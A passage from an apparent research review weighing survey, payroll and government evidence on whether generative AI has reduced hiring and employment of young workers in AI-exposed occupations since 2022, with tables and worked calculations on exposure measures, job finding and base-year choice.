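Measures based on usage data have a similar problem. Yin and Ogut kept the same survey data and statistical method and changed only the source of the AI conversations. Among workers under 25, higher exposure went with higher employment on a measure based on Claude, but with lower employment on one based on Microsoft's Copilot. Reweighting the Claude-based measure to match the US workforce cut its estimated effect on workers of all ages by 93%. The correction may go too far, since it moves large occupations such as cashiers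 up the ranking, and an occupation's size is a poor guide to what AI can do in it. Still, a small effect found with a single measure is weak evidence, particularly if the measure is based on one company's users. A gap of ten percentage points or more that appears on several measures is much harder to attribute to how occupations were scored.

### What else exposed occupations have in common

Most measures show higher exposure in better-paid work, according to a review of many studies by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025). Using β, Mouchel and colleagues put average exposure at 0.18 for the lowest-paid fifth of US workers and 0.50 for the highest-paid fifth.

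Anthropic's two groups already differed before ChatGPT was released. From August to October 2022, workers in the top quarter earned 47% more on average than those with zero coverage. They were also more likely to have a graduate degree (17.4% compared with 4.5%) and 16 percentage points more likely to be women.

Exposure also tends to rise with the preparation an occupation requires. Eloundou and colleagues found no workers with a β above 0.5 in the occupations listed in O\*NET as needing the least training and experience. The share of workers above that threshold was 34.5% in the second most demanding of the five groups and 26.5% in the most demanding. Graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' least exposed quintile.

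Exposed work is also mostly desk work that people can do from home, which makes the effects of AI hard to tell apart from those of remote work. All but a few occupations in the most exposed quintile can be done remotely, compared with only two in the least exposed quintile. Exceptions to this pattern include bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists, who have fairly high exposure but generally have to be on site, and lawyers, sales managers and family therapists, who can work remotely but have relatively low exposure.

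## What surveys show about job finding in exposed occupations

Unemployed people from AI-exposed occupations are taking longer to find work than before ChatGPT. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary, shows that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, especially among young workers. Workers in exposed occupations were not leaving or losing their jobs any faster than before, so the rise came from slower job finding.

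A hiring freeze would produce this pattern. But surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so the result applies mainly to young people who had already worked in exposed occupations.

Young graduates' prospects were also worsening long before generative AI. *Are Young College Graduates Losing Their Edge in the Job Market?* (Cline and Kaymak, 2025) reports that their job-finding rate has been declining since about 2000. Graduates in their twenties still have lower unemployment than people of the same age with only a high school diploma, but the gap is the smallest since the late 1970s. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so anyone who compares 2022 with 2026 without allowing for this older trend may mistake part of it for an effect of AI.

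### Unemployment, job finding and job loss by exposure

Ahn and Carollo, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, measure job finding among workers of all ages. They divide workers in the Current Population Survey into four groups by β, the score for how much of an occupation's work AI could speed up, and follow the groups to May 2026.

| Exposure score (β) | Share of labour force | Rise in unemployment rate since end of 2022 |
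|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 34% | 0.4 points |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 43% | 0.4 points |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 19% | 0.6 points |
| 0.75 and above | 4% | 1.4 points |

Almost all of the difference comes from a group that makes up 4% of the labour force and includes software developers, bookkeepers and data entry keyers. In earlier years, unemployment in the less exposed groups rose and fell more with the economy. Ahn and Carollo therefore doubt that an ordinary slowdown explains why the most exposed group has now done worst.

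The figures leave out people with no work history to base an exposure score on, most of whom are new to the labour force. When Ahn and Carollo include them with estimated scores, the rise in the least exposed group increases from 0.4 to 0.9 points. If the rise in the most exposed group stays near 1.4 points, the gap between the two groups halves. The size of the gap therefore depends on how researchers score people who have never had a job, many of whom are young.

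Ahn and Carollo attribute the rise in the top group's unemployment mainly to slower job finding, although its separation rate also edged up more than the others. Even a slight increase in separations can noticeably raise unemployment in this group. Starting from the group's average rates since 2012, monthly job finding would have to fall from 24.4% to about 17% to raise unemployment by 1.4 points on its own. An increase in monthly separations from 0.8% to 0.9%, which is hard to see on a chart, would alone add 0.4 points. Slower job finding is probably the larger cause, but this evidence doesn't rule out a contribution from job losses.

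Ahn and Carollo also estimate each industry's AI adoption from the share of its job advertisements that list AI or machine-learning skills. Among workers with above-average exposure, unemployment rose by almost one percentage point in high-adoption industries and by about half a point in low-adoption ones. Among workers with low exposure, it rose by 0.4 points in low-adoption industries and fell slightly for the small group in high-adoption ones.

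AI would produce this ordering if it reduced demand only for people whose tasks it can do, and only where employers use it. But the industries differ in other ways. Highly exposed workers in industries with high AI adoption are typically software developers in computer services and financial managers in banks, while those in industries with low adoption include hospital nurses and construction managers. A technology slump would hurt the developers but not the nurses, even if no one used AI.

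Ahn and Carollo find that unemployed people with high AI exposure and high adoption were 7.7 percentage points less likely to find work in the next month than those with low exposure and low adoption. Their estimate uses 43,778 observations from 2023 to 2026 and controls for age, sex, education and the number of vacancies per job seeker in an occupation. The standard error is 0.9 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

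The estimate is precise, but it compares different groups of people after 2022 rather than the same groups before and after. High-exposure, high-adoption workers have long taken more time to find jobs. The gap, unadjusted for age or education, averaged 5.6 points between 2012 and 2026, and ChatGPT was unavailable for about three-quarters of that period. Most of the 7.7 points therefore probably predates ChatGPT. The calculation also counts anyone who drops out of the survey as not having found a job, which would miscount people who moved away to start one.

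Ahn and Carollo use the same equation to predict each job seeker's chance of finding work. These predictions have spread further apart since 2023, almost entirely because of the AI terms. The wider spread is not separate evidence that employers became less willing to hire exposed workers, because the equation's weights are the same in every year. The predictions diverge only when the inputs do, and one of those inputs, the industry adoption score, rose sharply in 2024 and 2025.

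Any effect on the economy as a whole is modest. Ahn and Carollo estimate that the underlying unemployment rate, which excludes the effects of the business cycle, has risen by about 0.2 percentage points since the end of 2022, and that high-exposure workers account for most of the rise. They stress that the estimate is very uncertain. Their method also assumes that cycles last about three years, so a longer hiring slump could look like a permanent change.

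In the first half of 2026, job finding among high-exposure, high-adoption workers partly recovered, and vacancies per job seeker rose. Ahn and Carollo suggest this was because employers had become less uncertain about the economy and about what AI can do. The recovery does not fit the simple account that hiring keeps falling as more firms use AI.

### Young people starting exposed jobs

Anthropic's job-start rate for people aged 22 to 25 comes closer than these figures to showing whether fewer young people are getting into exposed occupations. The rate held steady at about 2% a month in occupations where Claude had no measured use, but fell by about half a percentage point in the most exposed quarter of occupations. The two rates visibly separated in 2024. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, starts in exposed occupations were 14% lower than in 2022. Workers over 25 showed no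 such decrease.

A divergence in job-finding rates in 2024 fits an AI explanation better than one in 2022 would, but 2022 was an unusually good year for hiring, so using it as the baseline makes later declines look larger.

The estimated 14% fall is also only just statistically significant. If that means at the usual 5% level, plausible values range from almost no fall to a fall of about 28%. Such estimates are based on small numbers of people starting jobs. For example, if the survey followed 3,000 young people from one month to the next and 60 of them started exposed jobs, a 14% fall would mean about eight fewer people. Chance alone would often change a monthly count by that much.

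Many of the missing starts may be moves between employers that never took place, rather than lost jobs. A shortfall of half a percentage point a month adds up to 6% of the age group in a year. If every missing start left one fewer young person in exposed work, employment there would have fallen far more than it did. Atkinson and Yamco find that among 20-to-24-year-olds, the employment share of the most exposed third of occupations slipped from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. Their age band and exposure groups differ slightly from Anthropic's, but hardly enough to explain the gap. Fewer young people must also have been leaving exposed jobs, as would happen if fewer were switching employers. Ahn and Carollo find that job switching did fall most among the most exposed workers.

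A young person who stays at one bank instead of moving to another may miss out on a pay rise, but she still works in banking. Entry from outside the labour force matters more to the claim about beginners, and Atkinson and Yamco do find a decline there. Among young people entering the labour force, the share who immediately found work in the most exposed occupations fell by more than three percentage points from its peak in November 2023, while the share who did so in the least exposed occupations held steady. They looked at earlier business cycles and concluded that this was not a typical cyclical pattern, but they caution that something else correlated with exposure, such as education, could explain it.

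They did not find the same pattern among young people who were already unemployed. Job finding fell in all six of their groups (two age bands at three levels of exposure), and the young, most exposed group did not stand out. Nor did more young people in exposed occupations become unemployed. In their data, exposed occupations are losing young workers mainly because fewer people enter them from outside the labour force.

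*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* extends the employment figures to September 2026. In the CPS, the ratio of employment in exposed jobs to employment in other jobs fell by about 12% among 22-to-25-year-olds relative to people aged 30 to 49. The number of young people in exposed jobs hardly changed, so most of this relative fall reflects growth in other jobs or among older workers. The size of the fall also depends on how the data are weighted. When every combination of occupation, state and month gets equal weight, so that a small occupation in Wyoming counts as much as software development in California, the fall is about 2% and is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

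Anthropic also found that since ChatGPT's release, the unemployment rate in the most exposed quarter of occupations has risen only slightly relative to occupations with no measured use of Claude. The increase was indistinguishable from zero, and the rate for young workers in exposed occupations was flat.

The test could have missed a substantial effect. Anthropic estimates that the test could detect a relative rise in unemployment of about one percentage point. Unemployment in the exposed quarter of workers was around 3%, so the test would have revealed a doubling like the one in the Great Recession but might have missed a 25% increase. This limit is for workers of all ages combined. The sample has far fewer young workers, so an effect on them alone would have to be larger to be detected.

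Ahn and Carollo's figures show how this could happen. Their two most exposed groups make up 23% of the labour force, about the size of Anthropic's exposed quarter. Weighted by group size, the rises of 0.6 and 1.4 points average 0.7 points, only 0.3 more than in the less exposed groups. That difference is well below the one point that Anthropic could detect. The comparison is rough because the two studies measure exposure differently, but a sharp rise in a few occupations could easily go unnoticed in an average over a quarter of the workforce.

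### Experienced job seekers

Recent research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond suggests that experienced job seekers are doing relatively badly, the opposite of what we would expect if AI mainly replaced beginners. Borovičková and Macaluso sort people in the Current Population Survey (CPS) by how steadily they work. About 55% of the population is strongly attached to the labour force and almost always employed. Another 14% wants to work just as consistently but becomes unemployed more often, and the remaining 31% is often outside the labour force.

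Between November 2022 and September 2025, the job-finding rate fell by 13 percentage points for strongly attached workers and by 2 points for workers with more frequent unemployment. The rate falls more for strongly attached workers in every recession, but the difference is usually smaller. In the Great Recession, it fell by 19 points for strongly attached workers and by 10 points for the other group.

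Borovičková and Macaluso also divide workers by exposure, using a measure that compares their tasks with AI patents. People from highly exposed occupations have had the largest declines in job finding since 2023. The decline among new labour-force entrants of all ages was modest compared with the decline among people who had lost or left a job.

This result does not contradict Anthropic's finding that job starts fell only among the young, because a serious drop in job finding among unemployed experienced workers makes little difference to the job-start rate of all experienced workers. Few of them are unemployed, so most of their job starts come from changing employers. Suppose that 30 out of 1,000 experienced workers are unemployed and their monthly job-finding rate falls from 30% to 24%. The number who find jobs each month then falls from nine to about seven. If another 20 workers change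 employers each month, total starts fall only from 29 to 27.

The Richmond findings are harder to reconcile with the idea that experience protects people from AI. An employer may keep a senior accountant because she knows its clients, but much of that knowledge loses its value once she has to look for work elsewhere. A hiring freeze would then hurt her as well as a new graduate, because neither has a job to keep. The findings therefore fit a general reluctance to hire in exposed occupations better than a change that affects only beginners.

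Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, also reports that workers aged 35 and over are affected most, with job searches lasting about five weeks longer. Ahn and Carollo find that, among unemployed people from the most exposed occupations, the share aged 25 to 54 was five percentage points higher in 2023–2026 than in 2012–2019, while the share aged 24 or under was two points lower. Only about a tenth of the unemployed group with high exposure and high adoption is aged 24 or under, so the group's poor results mostly describe older people.

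These figures could still understate the problem for the young, because they leave out graduates who never get an exposed job.

The slowdown also extends well beyond exposed occupations. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, calculate how much each group contributed to the fall in the rate at which people left unemployment between July 2023 and March 2026. Leaving unemployment here includes giving up the search as well as finding a job. Apart from small changes in the make-up of the unemployed, the calculation is:

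**Contribution of a group = its share of the unemployed × the fall in its exit rate**

Suppose one group makes up 10% of the unemployed and its monthly exit rate falls by 12 percentage points, while another makes up 40% and its rate falls by 4 points. The smaller group's rate falls three times as much, but this lowers the overall rate by only 1.2 points, compared with 1.6 for the larger group.

The pattern is similar in the United States. The rate of leaving unemployment fell most among workers in exposed occupations with strong attachment to the labor force, but because they are a small share of the unemployed, they account for at most about a third of the total decline. Less exposed workers account for roughly half. The largest single contribution came from less exposed workers who are often unemployed.

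Borovičková and Macaluso attribute the fall in job finding common to all groups to the state of the economy, and the extra fall among strongly attached, exposed workers to AI. The attribution to AI is questionable because a slump in technology and office work may be enough to produce such a gap. A similar gap opened briefly in the early 2000s, which they link to the spread of personal computers, but those years also saw the end of the dot-com boom and a recession.

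AI may not be the main reason a 23-year-old can't find a job, even if it has reduced hiring in the occupation she wants. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026), long-term unemployment is more common than before the pandemic in most combinations of age and education. College graduates are still less likely than others to be long-term unemployed, but that advantage is shrinking.

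### Recent graduates in summer 2026

Fairlie and Wu tested whether AI had caused a jump in unemployment among the graduates of 2026. They expected any effect to be easiest to see that summer, because firms were using AI more widely and a new class was entering the labour market. They used the CPS to follow people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree but no higher qualification and were not enrolled in education.

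Unemployment among young graduates rose in June and began to fall in July and August, as in earlier summers. It did not rise significantly compared with the previous four years, or relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one did not change this result. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to how much of an occupation's work could be done remotely.

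The survey result is strong evidence against a sudden, large rise in graduate unemployment, but it doesn't rule out a smaller or earlier effect. If the survey reached 1,000 recent graduates in each of two summers and 8% of them were unemployed, the 95% margin of error on the change would be about 2.4 percentage points either way, so an increase of one point could easily go undetected.

The same weak market may also have affected the comparison groups. The Economic Policy Institute notes that unemployment has risen over the past three years among young workers with and without degrees, and takes this as a sign that AI is probably not the cause. However, AI could contribute to both increases if graduates who cannot get office jobs take jobs that would otherwise have gone to non-graduates. The difference between the groups would then understate AI's effect. This would require a good deal of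 displacement, and a broad hiring slowdown is a simpler explanation.

Averages over all graduates also hide differences between occupations. If a quarter of graduates look for highly exposed jobs and AI raises their unemployment rate by two percentage points, the rate for all graduates rises by only half a point. The Economic Policy Institute reports that 85% of young graduates work in occupations where employment has grown strongly in recent years, so problems in the remaining occupations may have little effect on the average. Smith (2026) concludes in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* that AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people. This could happen without a noticeable rise in unemployment among all graduates.

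### How far the results can be reconciled

| Study | People | Period or comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaymak | Workers by occupation, with the young separately | Since late 2022 | Slower job finding and higher unemployment in exposed occupations, especially for the young |
| Ahn and Carollo | All ages, mostly by last occupation | End of 2022 to May 2026 | Unemployment up 1.4 points in the most exposed group, 0.4 in the least |
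| Anthropic | Ages 22 to 25, by occupation entered | 2022 with the average since ChatGPT | Job starts down 14% in exposed occupations |
| Atkinson and Yamco | Ages 20 to 24 and 25 to 55 | November 2022 to September 2025 | Less entry into exposed jobs from outside the labour force |
| Borovičková and Macaluso | All ages, by work history | November 2022 to September 2025 | Job finding down 13 points for the strongly attached |
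| Fairlie and Wu | Graduates aged 22 to 25 | Summer 2026 with the previous four years | No significant rise in unemployment |

The choice of outcome explains much of the disagreement. Fewer starts in exposed occupations need not mean higher unemployment among graduates.

Age explains less of the fall in hiring than the public debate suggests. Job starts fell only among the young, but job finding fell most among people with steady work histories. Surveys tend to find the decline among experienced workers when they classify the unemployed by their last job, and among beginners when they classify people by the job they enter. Both groups may face the same reluctance among employers to hire.

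The choice of base year accounts for part of the contrast with Fairlie and Wu. Most of the other studies start in 2022, when hiring was strong, so they include the whole decline since then, whatever its cause. Fairlie and Wu compare summer 2026 with the same season in each of the four preceding years. If AI had begun to reduce hiring by 2024, as the timing of Anthropic's result would suggest, some of its effect was already present in the summers of 2024 and 2025, and comparing 2026 with them measures only the change since. SIEPR puts new graduates' unemployment at 5.6% in early 2026, after a rise of 1.6 points, so much of the deterioration came before summer 2026. The base year doesn't explain the whole contrast, because Fairlie and Wu found no significant increase relative to 2022 either.

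Kaymak finds that unemployment rose more in exposed occupations, particularly among the young, while Anthropic finds that it was flat for young workers in exposed occupations. Both studies look at unemployment, so the difference may come from their timing or from how they measure exposure. Anthropic published its results in March 2026, eight months before Kaymak. It measures exposure by how people use Claude, whereas Kaymak measures it by what AI can do. Applying both measures to the same months of data would show which explains the difference.

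## What payroll and government records show about hiring

The Current Population Survey is too small to track young workers in a single occupation. Each month it reaches between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22 to 25, and its estimates for groups this small often change by 20% or more from one month to the next. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead use payroll records, which cover millions of workers and show when each one joins or leaves an employer. A Census Bureau study uses government records in a similar way. Both found that employment of young people in work exposed to AI fell after 2022, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. The size of the national decline is less certain, because a large government survey shows a much smaller decline than the payroll data.

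### The payroll sample

The records come from ADP, which runs payroll for firms that together employ more than 26 million US workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use only firms that appear every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Those firms employ 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers under 70 in any month. A smaller panel of firms whose records go back to January 2018 covers more of the period before ChatGPT.

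The main panel follows the same firms throughout, so new ADP clients aren't mistaken for new hiring. But this limits the sample to firms that survived for more than five years, which tend to grow faster. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the panel rose by 6.3%, compared with 3.1% for all US nonfarm payrolls.

ADP has no job title for about 30% of the workers. The researchers fill in each missing title with the same person's most recent one or, if there isn't one, their next one. With this method, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile fell by 12% between November 2022 and June 2026. If the researchers instead drop workers without a title, the decline is 8%. Employment in the least exposed quintiles grew under both methods, so the choice of method affects the size of the divergence but not whether it appears.

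### What the 19% means

From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and rose by about 10% in the other three. To find how far the exposed group is below where it would be had it kept pace, divide what is left of it by what it would have become:

**1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19**

The 19% figure compares employment in exposed occupations with what it would have been if it had grown as fast as in less exposed ones, so it does not mean that 19% of young workers in exposed occupations lost their jobs. Out of every 1,000 young workers in the sample in November 2022, about 570 were in the two most exposed quintiles and 430 in the other three. By June 2026, the first group had shrunk to about 507 and the second had grown by 10% to 473. If the first group had also grown by 10%, it would have had 627 workers, 120 more than it did.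 Of those 120 jobs, 63 existed in 2022 and the other 57 would have been new. Total employment in the age group fell by only about 2%.

The calculation behind the 63 missing jobs compares two different groups of people, because almost everyone who was 22 to 25 in November 2022 had turned 26 by June 2026. The later group found fewer jobs in exposed occupations than the earlier group had, so the figure does not mean that 63 people were dismissed.

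The 19% figure also is not directly comparable with the study's earlier estimates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a relative decline of 13% in an earlier version and 16% in November 2025, using data through September. Both estimates came from a regression that removes anything affecting all of a firm's young workers equally. The 19% figure does not include this adjustment, so the increase from 13% to 16% to 19% does not show how fast the gap grew. On the current measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later.

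Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer the simpler measure because it requires no modelling choices, although combining the top two quintiles is itself a choice. That grouping fits the data, which show a gap between the third and fourth quintiles. Compared with the least exposed quintile, young workers' employment grew by 4 percentage points more in the second quintile and 1 point less in the third, and neither difference is statistically significant. Growth was 15 points lower in the fourth quintile and 18 points lower in the fifth. An occupation's exact exposure score therefore seems to matter less than whether it is in the top two quintiles.

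Computer occupations and technology firms do not explain most of the gap. In the panel that starts in 2021, employment grew 19.3 points less in the quintile most exposed to AI than in the least exposed quintile. The gap is 19.0 points without computer occupations and 16.6 points without technology firms.

Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reports that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, the 34th month in a row with a year-on-year fall. Employment in the least exposed jobs was flat over the same year, so growth there no longer explains why the gap between the two groups of jobs is widening.

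### Fewer hires, not more departures

Employment can fall because firms hire fewer people or because more people leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a separation whenever a worker disappears from a firm's records, and they calculate the separation rate as they do the hiring rate. Since 2022 both rates have fallen at every age and every level of exposure to AI. Among young workers, the separation rate fell at least as much in the most exposed quintile as in the least exposed. If employers had been replacing young staff with AI, the rate in the most exposed quintile should have fallen less or risen. Hiring rates in the two quintiles did diverge after 2022, but they had also moved differently during the pandemic.

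When fewer workers leave, hiring can fall because employers have fewer posts to refill, but that alone would not change employment. Suppose a group of firms normally loses 300 young workers a year and hires 300. If departures and hires both drop to 270, employment stays the same. If departures drop to 270 but hires drop to 230, employment falls by 40. Since employment in exposed occupations did fall, hiring must have dropped by more than departures did.

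The separation rate includes both quits and dismissals, so it can fall while layoffs rise when few people quit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in occupations exposed to AI. The payroll results make layoffs an unlikely main cause of the gap, but they don't rule out some increase in layoffs.

Starting pay for young recruits shows no clear relationship with an occupation's exposure to AI. This counts against the idea that young people have lost interest in exposed jobs, because employers would then probably have had to offer more to attract them. But starting pay did not fall in exposed occupations either, as it might have if employers wanted fewer beginners. Wages may be slow to adjust, and the records cover only base pay, not the bonuses and shares that matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

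### Older workers in the same occupations

The table below shows employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 at each age, in percentage points relative to the least exposed quintile. It uses the panel of firms that starts in 2018.

| Age | Fourth quintile | Most exposed quintile |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −14.5 | −17.9 |
| 26–30 | −6.4 | −4.8 |
| 31–34 | −4.5 | −1.4 |
| 35–40 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
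| 41–49 | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| 50 and over | +1.5 | −0.9 |

Among workers over 30, the only difference statistically significant at the 5% level is the 6.5-point gain for those aged 41 to 49. These figures are hard to reconcile with a collapse in demand for exposed work in general.

A hiring freeze in exposed occupations fits these results better. Suppose that new recruits normally make up 40% of young workers and 15% of older ones each year, and that employers cut hiring by a fifth at all ages. In the first year, employment would fall by 8% among young workers but by only 3% among older ones. The standard errors for older workers are about 3 points, so a 3% fall could go undetected. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against a broad loss of exposed jobs than it is evidence that employers have singled out beginners.

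Payroll records cover only people with jobs, so they don't contradict the survey evidence that experienced people from AI-exposed occupations are struggling to find work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also doubt that the gap arises only because people in exposed occupations tend to start their careers later. They see a similar divergence among 18-to-21-year-olds, for whom the difference in starting age is smaller. This evidence is useful but not decisive, because that group is small and its employment is more volatile.

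### Automating and assisting uses of AI

If AI is reducing demand for beginners, the effect should be larger in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI than in those where they use it for help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test this with Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. They measure how much people use Claude for each occupation's tasks, how much of that use is automated, and how much is assistive. They put all three measures into one regression because occupations that score high on one often score high on the others.

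The figures below show how much faster or slower employment grew for each additional standard deviation of automated or assistive use, with the other two measures held constant. A standard deviation is a typical distance between an occupation and the average.

| Age | Automated use | Assistive use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 points | +1.6 points (not significant) |
| 26–30 | −3.6 points | +1.0 points (not significant) |
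| 41–49 | −0.8 points (not significant) | +2.4 points |

Claude usage data from later in 2025 and early 2026 give a similar result for automated use, with an estimate of −8.4 points for the youngest group. For assistive use, the youngest group's estimate changes sign but stays close to zero. Assistive use is therefore associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40, but there is no evidence that it has helped beginners.

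This is the most specific evidence in the study, since a general slump in office work would not obviously hit occupations with one kind of AI use harder than those with the other. But the occupations with little assistive use include many in which people hardly use Claude at all, although the results are similar without them. The usage data also come from 2025 and 2026, after much of the fall in employment had happened. Some of the automation may therefore be a result of the fall in hiring, if firms that had already stopped hiring juniors gave the leftover routine work to AI.

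Young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19% in the states with the most Claude use relative to their workforce, and fell least in the states with the least use. But states also differ in other ways, including their mix of industries. The fall was also larger in the West (21%) than in the South (7%).

### Government records by industry

In *You’re (not) Hired*, Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, government statistics that link employers to their employees. These statistics are more representative of the country than one payroll company's clients. Tucker sorts combinations of industry and state by AI exposure and follows workers aged 22 to 24. The data identify a worker's industry but not their occupation, so a cleaner at a software company counts as exposed, while an accountant at a restaurant chain may not.

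The number of young people hired in the most exposed quintile dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release and stayed low. Over the next ten quarters, young workers' employment there fell by 12% after statistical adjustment, mainly because fewer were hired, while employment in less exposed industries was stable. The hiring rate later recovered because this workforce had shrunk, not because the number of hires returned to its old level.

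A few sectors dominate the most exposed quintile, so a slump in one of them could have produced the result. *You're (not) Hired* shows that higher exposure goes with fewer young hires and lower young employment in most sectors, which makes that explanation less likely. Hires to replace people who had left also dropped suddenly for young people compared with older workers in the same industries. Employers were leaving junior posts empty, as the hiring-freeze account predicts.

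The decline is larger than we might expect if AI affected only exposed occupations. Suppose 60% of young workers in the exposed industries do exposed work, and their employment fell by 15% relative to everyone else's. Total employment of young workers in those industries would then fall by 9%. A fall of 12% would require a higher share of exposed workers, a larger effect on them, or weaker hiring across the whole industry.

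The timing also fits an AI explanation poorly, because few firms were using language models that early. Some employers may have postponed hiring in anticipation of AI, but a correction after the hiring boom could have started in the same quarter. Tucker finds some evidence that trends had begun to shift around the start of the pandemic.

At first sight, the two studies describe different events: a sudden drop in hiring in the government data and a steadily widening gap in the payroll data. But a single cut in hiring lowers employment for years, as in the earlier example of firms that hired 240 people a year instead of 300. If a constant share of the group leaves or turns 26 each year, the gap after *t* years is:

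**Gap = final gap × (1 − share who stay each year^t)**

If half the group leaves each year and employers cut hiring once, in November 2022, the employment gap would reach 84% of its final size by July 2025 and 92% by June 2026. A gap of 15% in July 2025 would then grow to about 16% by June 2026. The actual figure was 19%, which suggests that employers made further cuts. But if only 30% leave each year, the gap would grow to almost 18%, and a single cut would explain most of the widening. A growing employment gap is therefore weaker evidence of a growing effect than it appears.

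### Whether the payroll result holds nationally

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their results with the American Community Survey (ACS), a large annual household survey by the Census Bureau. In the ADP sample, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew by 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In the ACS, the difference was 2.2 points. The 95% confidence interval for the ACS estimate runs from a relative fall of 5.5 points to a relative rise of 1.1 points, which includes zero but excludes a gap as large as the one in the ADP sample.

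The two sources cover different mixes of workers. The ADP panel has more large firms and very few with under ten employees. Its top two exposure quintiles also contain 66% of its young women and 51% of its young men, compared with 41% and 34% in the ACS. But limiting the ACS to full-time civilian employees, as in the ADP data, leaves the difference almost unchanged at 1.9 points.

The contrast varies greatly by sector. The last two columns show employment growth in the most exposed quintile minus growth in the least exposed, in percentage points.

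| Sector | Share of young workers, ADP | Share, ACS | Gap, ADP | Gap, ACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | 34% | 22% | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Goods production | 23% | 20% | −3.7 | +5.7 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 18% | 21% | −10.9 | −4.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | 16% | 24% | −7.4 | +24.5 |
| Leisure and other services | 10% | 14% | −8.0 | −1.5 |

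The national ACS survey closely matches the ADP payroll data in professional, information and financial services, where much of the office work at the centre of the debate is done. The ACS gap is imprecise, with an interval from 7 to 35 points, mainly because few young people in these industries do unexposed work. The decline in the most exposed quintile is measured more precisely, with young workers' employment falling by 8% in the ACS, with an interval of 4% to 12%, and by 6% in ADP.

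Most of the disagreement between ADP and the ACS comes from differences within sectors, especially education, health and public administration, where the ACS shows exposed young workers doing much better than unexposed ones. The mix of industries in ADP's data explains little of it. Weighting the ADP gaps by the ACS sector shares would reduce ADP's gap only from 13 points to about 11.

Part of that result may come from a change in the survey's weights, which are the number of people each ACS respondent represents. In 2024 the Census Bureau revised its population totals after improving its estimates of immigration. Young people in unexposed occupations are less likely to be the head of a household or that person's partner, and the revision lowered their average weight more. This made growth in unexposed work look slower and so narrowed the gap.

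Counting respondents without weights widens the ACS gap from 2.2 to 4.7 points. In education, health and public administration, the advantage of exposed workers shrinks from 24.5 to 11.2 points. Unweighted counts also change when different kinds of people answer the survey, but even without weights, the ACS gap is only about a third of ADP's.

Some young people may also have moved to employers that ADP covers poorly. If a graduate joins a five-person start-up instead of a large insurer, employment in exposed jobs falls in the ADP panel but not nationally. Brynjolfsson and colleagues get similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but that sample still includes few very small firms. They warn against applying the size of their estimate to the whole economy, so the 19% is best read as a figure for established, mostly larger employers. The ACS comparison also stops in 2024,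 and the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles in ADP's data has since grown to about 20 points.

### Comparing jobs within the same firm

Young people in jobs exposed to AI may also work for different firms from those in unexposed jobs. If software companies stopped recruiting while hospitals expanded, a hiring gap would open between programmers and nursing assistants even if no employer treated the two differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare groups of occupations within the same firm and month to remove such effects.

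An insurer might have 100 young workers in jobs highly exposed to AI and 100 in the least exposed jobs. If a company-wide freeze reduces each group to 90, the method shows no difference. If the first group falls to 80 and the second to 90, it shows a relative decline of 1 − 80/90, or 11%, in the highly exposed group.

The earlier headline figures of 13% and 16% came from this kind of estimate, which has proved fragile. Since the first release, the researchers have improved how they match ADP's occupation codes to exposure scores and filled in missing job titles. The table shows declines among 22-to-25-year-olds relative to the least exposed quintile. The strict rules require a firm to have at least ten young workers every month and a minimum number in each quintile.

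| Data and rules for including firms | Fourth quintile | Most exposed quintile |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 release, strict rules | 10% | 11% |
| Data to June 2026, strict rules | 12% | 5% (not significant) |
| Data to June 2026, minimal rules | 11% | 7% |

Under the strict rules, the estimated decline in hiring halved for the most exposed (fifth) quintile but stayed about the same for the fourth, so the decline is now larger in the fourth. If exposure alone determined how far hiring fell, we would expect the largest decline in the fifth.

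The 7% figure for the most exposed quintile is also little more than a third of the 19-point gap in the unadjusted data. Much of that gap therefore seems to reflect which firms young people work for, and not only which jobs they do. Weak hiring in technology and finance for reasons unrelated to AI could explain this. But the within-firm figure could also be too low, because if AI leads a firm to hire fewer beginners of every kind, the method treats this as a company-wide shock and removes it.

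## Choosing the base period: the hiring boom of 2021

Most of the estimates so far start in 2022. The 19% payroll gap and the slower job finding that Kaymak reports are measured from late that year, and Anthropic's 14% fall in job starts is relative to the 2022 average. A base period should represent normal conditions, but no year from 2020 to 2022 was normal. AEI, a Washington think tank, repeats *Reason* magazine's objection to the payroll study: with 2022 as the base, a post-pandemic correction in the technology sector could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

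### Where the boom happened

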